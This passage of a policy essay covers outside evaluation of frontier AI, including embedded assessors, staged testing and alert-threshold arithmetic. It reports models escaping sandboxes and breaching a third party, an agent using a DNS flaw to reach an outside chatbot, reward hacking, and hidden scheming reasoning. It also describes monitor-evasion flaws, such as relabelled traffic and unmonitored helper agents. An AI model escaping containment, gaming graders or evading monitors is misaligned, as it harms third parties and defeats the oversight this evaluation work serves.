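Letting testers send prompts still carries a medium risk of theft, because someone could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. But Hurel and colleagues rate it among the least risky types of access overall, and rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest. For a developer worried about its weights, this supports sharing checkpoints through an API and being more cautious about deeper access.

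The ratings are informed judgements based on research, public incidents and consultations with 39 experts, not measured frequencies, and the paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. The project, which Google supported, covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. The access-level labels are also not yet settled. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but move raw reasoning up to AL2.

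The matrix also has no separate rating for unfinished models. The danger most specific to early checkpoints is probably longer exposure. If a tester has a helpful-only version for six weeks instead of one, a thief has six times as long to steal the tester's password and use the model, with no refusals to overcome. The developer can reduce this risk by giving access to the helpful-only version only in the weeks the tester needs it.

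Other protections are ordinary security practice. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, session logs, screening of the evaluator's staff and reviews of unusual prompt patterns. They would have the developer handle the technical controls and both sides share most of the procedures and contract terms. Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts and on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents, both familiar from other industries. They think existing safeguards can manage even AL2, which involves considerably more than access to checkpoints. A company that already trusts an evaluator with a helpful-only release candidate seems to have little security reason to refuse access to a checkpoint under the same controls.

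Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies therefore rely on contracts, which can limit what the public learns. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

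A better contract could protect secrets while giving the developer less control. Under SecureBio's principles, developers may mark confidential business information for removal before publication, but they may not hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio also commits to stating whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

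## The case for placing outside evaluators inside the company

A tester with early checkpoints still sees only the versions the developer chooses to send. Embedded assessment instead brings testers inside the company, usually to work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as giving independent evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to what its own risk assessors have.

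Placing outside evaluators inside the company would give them continuous early access. They could test checkpoints during training, read the records of the training run and ask the engineers what changed. By the time a release candidate exists, they may have been studying earlier versions for months.

Placing evaluators inside the company would not replace pre-launch tests of the final checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on how developers use AI internally, and they leave those tests out of their paper because testers can usually run them through an API.

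### What evaluators can see from the inside

Training records can help explain where a model's bad behavior came from. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and the model can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. An outsider who has only the model can't inspect the grader and may not notice the behavior. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo's argument that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, can grow during training and then disappear from view. The model may have stopped writing down its reasoning, or learned to word it so that it looks harmless.

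During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. An embedded evaluator who saw such a rise could examine the training data from that period and test possible causes. Training records might have helped Apollo investigate the similar behavior it found in Claude Opus 4.6.

Some training faults would be even harder to find from outside. Anthropic disclosed that an error in its reward settings had tied rewards partly to the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Rewarding a model this way can teach it to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

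Embedded evaluators can also check how a developer monitors its own AI agents, the models that write code and run experiments for its staff. Developers use other models to flag harmful behaviour by these agents. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped monitoring. Yet in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on that kind of test. The published figure covered a different category of traffic, so outsiders could not have found the gap from it.

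That incident did not involve a launch. Pre-launch testing, however long, does not protect against a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it, or one the developer never plans to release.

### What the first trials found

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at a frontier AI company in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. An agent could change a single software setting so that its traffic no longer appeared to come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the monitors would skip it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. When an agent started helper agents, another bug left them entirely unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug less than 24 hours after METR found it.

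METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose anything it redacted.

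The same two organisations also worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but being on site did not make up for a shortage of time or missing records. They planned two days and needed six, with roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to get through. The AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluators could not query the model involved. About 10% of the agents' activity was also missing from the transcripts.

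The trials are good evidence that evaluators inside the company find faults that an API test would miss. They are weaker evidence about pre-launch testing, because they covered monitoring systems and an incident, and none involved assessing a model about to be released.

### How a permanent arrangement could work

An embedded assessment can have the same problem as a short testing window if it ends on a fixed date. The evaluators may run out of time, or avoid following up a surprising result because it would delay the planned work. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where this isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a stopgap.

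Regulators in other industries already place staff inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

The evaluators would combine evidence from direct access to systems, conversations with staff, and documents. Suppose an internal document states that a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions. An evaluator could read the study behind the figure, attack the live monitor to test it, and ask the engineers who run the monitor which attacks worry them. Each source can reveal errors in the others. If the evaluator asks for something more, Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer either grant the request or give a specific reason for refusing.

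The proposal also includes detailed public reports at least every quarter, with limits on redactions like those in SecureBio's principles. A named senior employee would answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. The evaluators would still have no vote on whether to release a model.

### Objections from developers and evaluators

The risk to trade secrets is greater on site, because an evaluator may overhear conversations or see systems that have nothing to do with the assessment. Developers can separate evaluators from unrelated work, restrict what they take home, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners already must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised.

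Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because evaluators do not need access keys that work over the internet. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. In the OpenAI monitoring exercise, the evaluators used company devices that never left the premises.

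Legal exposure is harder to remove. A court can order a company to hand over a report on its own failings, as one did with Capital One after a data breach. As long as embedded assessment is voluntary, a company that accepts it takes on a risk its rivals can avoid.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation organisations may have to move staff away from pre-launch testing, so a remedy for short testing windows could leave fewer people to use the windows that remain. Money may be less of a constraint, at least for METR, which secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR can't put the same person inside one company and on a launch test at another.

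Long placements also put independence at risk, because evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk but lose some of the knowledge that makes a long placement useful. Charnock et al. suggest having the evaluators' colleagues who are not embedded review the findings, which seems a reasonable compromise.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

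Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised to give an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the access Amodei described. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic also encourages its staff to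 share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

The exclusion of model architecture could matter because a new architecture might give a model more control over its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues list this control among the things evaluators could measure. METR may be able to observe the effect in tests but not examine its cause.

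Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute.
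- METR has the highest tier to itself, with employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, and some experts think this threatens the evaluators' independence.

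METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. The embedded team may not have produced it, but nobody can answer that sort of question by studying only a finished model.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Amodei's pledge on 12 September with a promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Most of the terms below come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

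| Assessor | Question | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | four months, with a team of six | selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | two reports, with confidential information redacted |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behaviour that existing tests missed? | not stated | samples of the run's checkpoints and transcripts, and its monitoring records | findings, with confidential information redacted |
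| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training? | six weeks | selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | findings, but none about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in a training run? | not stated | model internals | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

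Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first report will cover training incentives, and the second the other three claims. Apollo had no start date as of 16 November, and OpenAI may limit its access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

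METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors, provided they can settle its scope.

Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week study with a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. The second study would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, so it relates more directly to launches than the rest of the programme.

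Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than outside scrutiny, because its main audience is OpenAI's staff. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics argue that these terms do not match Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx argued that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots.

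Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

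The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. thezvi writes that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and that the firings could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

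OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it designed its procedures with the assessors' input to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

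Some of these restrictions are defensible. A remark in a corridor may be wrong, so it makes sense to check it before publication. Slack channels mix safety discussions with personal messages and business plans, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that access to them is hard to limit. But having to involve OpenAI is a serious weakness when an employee wants to raise a concern privately, and hearing such concerns is one of the main reasons to have outsiders in the building.

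The critics are right that OpenAI is not giving evaluators employee-like access. Its arrangement differs from Anthropic's more on access than on publication, since both companies allow redactions but not the suppression of bad news. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Still, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months with access to training data and checkpoints, far more than it had with Opus 4.6. If METR's broader monitoring study and Transluce's second assessment go ahead in 2027, it will be easier to believe OpenAI when it calls this a first phase.

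### Other developers and the White House Accord

As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded assessors. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea, according to Charnock and colleagues, but that is well short of a commitment.

Google and Meta have allowed a less intrusive kind of assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models, with the raw reasoning visible, and in sharing non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable and did not tie it to any launch, an advantage it shares with embedded assessment. But METR had to rely more on what each company told it than embedded evaluators would.

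The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may bring outsiders into more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed the voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before they have a common standard to apply.

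OpenAI has linked its four agreements to the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the agreements support its commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. The announcement did not mention Altman's September pledge, and thezvi takes this omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker promise.

An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules, which would fill the gap that thezvi identified. But a company could meet the December deadline just by hiring auditors, without giving them checkpoints, training records or office space. It's also unclear whether any of OpenAI's four assessors would count as its auditor. Microsoft is not a signatory.

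Illinois has gone further than the Accord by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. That would give outsiders a regular role inside these companies, but a yearly audit could easily miss a model that a company trains and launches between audits.

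## The case for testing at set stages and capability thresholds

In staged evaluation, the developer decides in advance which events during a model's development will trigger a test, such as a large increase in computing power or a move to internal use. It then tests the model whenever one occurs, even if it has not set a launch date. Illinois's audits, by contrast, are yearly, and most outside tests are timed to the launch.

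Staged evaluation, like early checkpoint access, means that evaluators don't have to rely solely on the last test before launch. It also covers models that a company uses internally and never releases.

### What can trigger a test

| Trigger | When the developer tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | after training has used a set multiple of the computing power behind the last tested model | better tools or post-training can add ability with little extra computing power |
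| Elapsed time | every few months | each interval covers more progress when progress speeds up |
| Measured ability | when the score on a cheap automatic test rises sharply or passes a set level | the cheap test may miss the ability that matters |
| Wider use | before more people can use the model, or before it can reach more systems | the model may already be dangerous during training |

Developers can combine these triggers. In the first version of its safety framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, so doubling both hardware and training efficiency quadruples it.

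Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes a normal year in which computing power and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a developer would reach a trigger set at a sixfold increase about every ten months. If progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, with two normal years' growth (81-fold) in one year, the developer would reach it about every five months.

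A compute trigger, unlike a calendar, adjusts automatically to faster progress. But ten months is a long time to go without a test, and a model can improve a lot in post-training in that time. Google DeepMind's separate three-month rule for fine-tuning helped fill the gap.

### Why a test before launch can come too late

The main argument for testing earlier is that a model can harm the public before it is released. METR made this case in a 2025 essay. METR accepted that testing just before release makes sense for cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful AI model can also harm people who have never used it.

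METR described three ways a model could cause harm before launch. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's computers. It might do this while still in training. A test shortly before launch does little to prevent theft and nothing about harm that has already happened inside the company.

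METR added that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can end the risks from customers' or staff's use of a model by withdrawing it, but somebody could still steal the weights for as long as the company holds them. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their precautions could not handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

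The essay didn't argue for dropping pre-launch tests, which METR called likely necessary but not sufficient, and it didn't treat earlier tests as enough either. A company that learns from testing that its model is worth stealing still needs security to prevent the theft.

Much of this was hypothetical when METR wrote it, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped and breached Hugging Face. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

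In another escape, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on a search task used a fault in its environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

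AISI now takes a similar view of the timing. On 12 October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself" and said that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. AISI wants to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards, but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

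These incidents are strong evidence that a model can do damage before release, but weaker evidence that scheduled tests would prevent it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and continuous monitoring, rather than a scheduled test, caught the September escape. Early testing can add to the danger if the developer gives hacking tasks to a poorly understood model that is weakly contained. Early testing is mainly useful for warning the developer to strengthen its precautions before the model improves further.

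### How early the warning has to come

A capability threshold is the level at which a model needs stronger precautions. A developer that waits until a test shows its model has reached this level will be late, because the model may have passed the threshold soon after the previous test and the precautions still take time to put in place. The developer therefore needs a lower alert threshold at which to act.

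The size of the gap depends on the worst case. Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold, so the developer carries on as normal. It will not test again until the full interval has passed. It then needs time to complete the test and more time to install the precautions, and the model may improve throughout. Its true ability may also have been higher than its score from the start, because of weak elicitation. The alert threshold has to allow for all of this:

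alert threshold = capability threshold − (growth per month × months for the interval, the test and the precautions) − allowance for weak elicitation

On an invented scale, the capability threshold is 100 and models improve by 1.2 points a month. The developer tests every three months, a test takes half a month, and the precautions take two months, so the model could gain 6.6 points over the total of 5.5 months. If weak elicitation might hide another 3 points, the alert threshold should be 100 − 6.6 − 3 = 90.4.

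This table follows a model that has just scored slightly below 90.4 and whose true ability is 3 points higher. The last column shows what happens if growth doubles and the developer doesn't change the alert threshold.

| Time since the last test | Event | True ability at 1.2 points a month | True ability at 2.4 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | the model narrowly avoids an alert | 93.4 | 93.4 |
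| 3 months | the next test starts | 97.0 | 100.6 |
| 3.5 months | the test ends and the developer learns of the alert | 97.6 | 101.8 |
| 5.5 months | the precautions are ready | 100.0 | 106.6 |

At the original pace, the precautions are ready just as the model reaches the threshold. At double the pace, the model crosses the threshold before the next test starts, and the company has a dangerous model without adequate precautions for almost three months.

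The developer could lower the alert threshold from 90.4 to 83.8, but this would cause more false alarms, because many models that score 84 will be months away from danger. The developer could also keep the threshold at 90.4 and test more often, but it would have to cut the whole process from 5.5 months to 2.75. The test and the precautions already take 2.5 months, which would leave about a week between tests.

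Preparing the precautions in advance would probably work better. If they were ready to switch on, the process would take 3.5 months, and the alert threshold could be 88.6 even with the faster growth. A developer could also stop training as soon as it gets an alert, which would limit further growth while it works on the precautions.

The formula assumes that ability grows steadily and that one number can measure it, and neither is quite true. A new training method might add ten points at once, and a model can improve at hacking without improving in biology. A developer also has to estimate next quarter's growth from past models. I would treat the result as a minimum margin if the inputs were certain, but they never are, so developers should choose cautious values and revise them often.

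Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the same idea without publishing a formula. Its alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that could reach a "critical capability level" before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for the existing margin, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

Google DeepMind can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also gives a company in a hurry an easy way to cancel an alert.

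### What current rules require

Capability thresholds are now common in frontier safety policies, but firm commitments on how often to test are less common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and every policy in METR's original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has moved away from the fixed testing intervals of 2024. In version 2.0 of its framework, it said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Under the current version, it carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.

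After a round of post-training on a later version of the model, Google DeepMind starts with a smaller check of that version's size, origins and benchmark scores, which may include some automated tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has become meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

This trigger is based on measured ability, but the full assessment still depends on external release. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind also requires safeguards, such as safety training and monitoring, only for external release. It requires them for high-risk internal use as well when a model reaches certain levels of AI research ability or misalignment risk. METR sets a stricter minimum, a test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

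#### Anthropic

Anthropic's regular interval applies to reports. The company has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models that Anthropic thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones.

A Risk Report explains how a model's abilities, the threats it might pose and the company's precautions relate to each other. Its advantage over a system card is that the schedule requires Anthropic to review the overall risk even when it has nothing to launch. But the schedule does not set when Anthropic tests each model. If the company tested only once every six months, the alert threshold in the invented example would have to fall from 90.4 to 86.8.

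Anthropic's capability thresholds are also difficult to turn into a test schedule. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. For AI research, it counts the threshold as passed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused the pace of progress to double. It acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research might be sensible. Without one, the company might not recognise the problem until AI had transformed its research.

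#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical." OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. This requirement can therefore take effect long before a launch.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra might become Critical in cybersecurity, and it gathered more evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

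This is roughly how an alert should work, with an early warning followed by more thorough tests and stronger safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. But the confirmation came only two weeks after the public warning on 18 August. OpenAI may have known earlier, but two weeks would be very little time to put precautions in place if they were not already under way.

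#### The European code and American guidance

The European code of practice comes closest to a general rule for staged testing. Its safety chapter requires signatories to carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automatic tests, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. These can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or user access, among other things. Each signatory chooses its own triggers and must describe and justify them in its safety framework.

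Signatories must also keep their reports to the EU's AI Office current. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities.

American guidance is less formal. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, including the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. The agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and say none of these should start until the company's leadership is satisfied, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The separate White House framework also has a capability threshold, but its benchmarks are classified, so outsiders cannot judge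 its safety margin.

#### How firm the commitments are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The median for risk treatment, the category that includes continuous monitoring against set thresholds, was 21%.

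They also found that most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. This wording matters for staged testing because a promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, whereas outsiders can notice when a company breaks a promise to test every three months.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not their practice, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since revised their frameworks. A company may well test more often than it promises. But of the three developers discussed here, only Anthropic has adopted a regular interval in its own policy, and that interval applies to its reports.

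### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the company's process for handling a model from training to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The table uses details from 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Tests before the stage begins | Main protections |
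|---|---|---|---|
| Research | trains and tests it in isolated environments | not specified | isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | lets staff use it for real work outside those environments | tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour | alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | offers it widely to people and organisations | further alignment and safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside tests | alignment, filters and investigations after the fact |

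Internal deployment is the most important stage to add to the testing schedule. At that point a model may gain access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. A misbehaving agent with access to the company's code could damage the systems used to build and run later models, whereas in a sandbox it might only spoil an experiment.

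Before that move, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. It also replays records of staff using Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model would have acted. It keeps monitoring the model once staff are using it and reviews the resulting alerts before external release, so each stage can supply evidence for the next.

An earlier case shows the value of a limited period of internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that staff using a model built for very long tasks had encountered new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and that the company had paused access.

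The review gives the least guidance on timing for the research stage, although that stage can last for months. OpenAI has begun to address this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company also counts signs of misalignment at successive steps of training and, according to its *How we measure alignment*, uses these counts to help decide whether to continue or modify a run.

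OpenAI still makes the final decision at every stage, so a stage review can stop a model only if the company agrees. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may review the evidence and recommend safeguards. Under its framework, senior management can reject those recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

### Whether outsiders take part

Developers usually run the tests at these triggers themselves. OpenAI specifies outside tests only before external deployment, and only for its most capable models. A model's move from research to internal use does not trigger outside testing, even though METR's argument applies most strongly at that point.

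OpenAI's four embedded assessors partly make up for this. Their first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But a new model could pass its internal review the day after an assessor leaves.

Outsiders can do the relevant tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, and AISI also tested how well monitors could follow the model's behaviour. OpenAI itself checks the model's alignment and how well it can be monitored before internal deployment, and it could invite outsiders to run some of their tests at that earlier stage.

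Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed" when a model reaches an alert threshold, so the company can decide that it needs none. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the policy, criticises its reliance on internal judgment and its limited external accountability.

Anthropic ties outside review to a capability threshold more directly. Once its models can automate AI research to the level described above, it plans to have at least one expert, disinterested outside party review its Risk Reports. But reviewing a report is different from testing a model, and this threshold is extremely high. METR's team inside Anthropic may be more useful because it can examine models without waiting for any trigger.

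The European code does not fill the gap, because its lighter evaluations do not have to follow Appendix 3, which contains both the 20-day example and the rules on independent evaluators. A company can therefore use its own staff at every trigger point and bring in independent evaluators only for the full assessment.

AISI's access also depends on release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that voluntary agreements give AISI access to models before deployment. If a company never plans to deploy a model, AISI may never get access to it under these agreements.

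Staged evaluation alone therefore does little to lengthen an outside tester's window. It could help if the developer agreed to notify the tester and provide the checkpoint whenever a model reached an alert threshold. The model's capabilities would then determine when testing began, and the developer could set the launch date afterward.

### The burden on small testing teams

The obvious objection is that more stages mean more tests, and there are already too few testers. AISI, one of the best-staffed government teams with over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Testing each at four stages would have required more than 120 evaluations. Smaller groups, such as CAISSI, would struggle even more.

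Testers can save time by using light tests to decide when a model needs a full one. Suppose a team follows six models a year and a full test takes the whole team four weeks. One full test of each model would take 24 weeks. Full tests at four stages would take 96 weeks, which one team can't fit into a year. If the team instead spent a week on a light test of each model at each stage, and one light test in four led to a full test, the total would be 48 weeks.

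That is half the cost of full tests at every stage, but twice the cost of testing once. The light tests should get cheaper over time, because the team can reuse the tasks and automate most of the work. Google DeepMind already uses this approach for new versions of its models, and AISI's three tiers of testing follow the same principle.

Light tests also use less thorough elicitation, so they need a larger allowance in the margin formula. If the allowance in the invented example rose from 3 points to 6, the alert threshold would fall from 90.4 to 87.4. A model would reach the threshold two and a half months sooner, and the team would have to run more full tests, losing some of the time it had saved. If the team kept the old allowance to avoid that work, it could miss a dangerous model.

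Developers could take over much of the routine work. An outside tester could supply an automatic test, the developer's staff could run it at each trigger, and the tester could step in when the score passed the alert threshold. The tester would need a way to check that the developer had run the test properly, and would need to keep some tasks secret so the developer could not train on them. Even so, checking a sample of results takes far less time than running every test.

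Testers can also be selective about which models they test. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Limiting staged tests to those models would leave out many minor updates, though a light test should check a developer's claim that an update is minor.

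## The case for continuing to test after release

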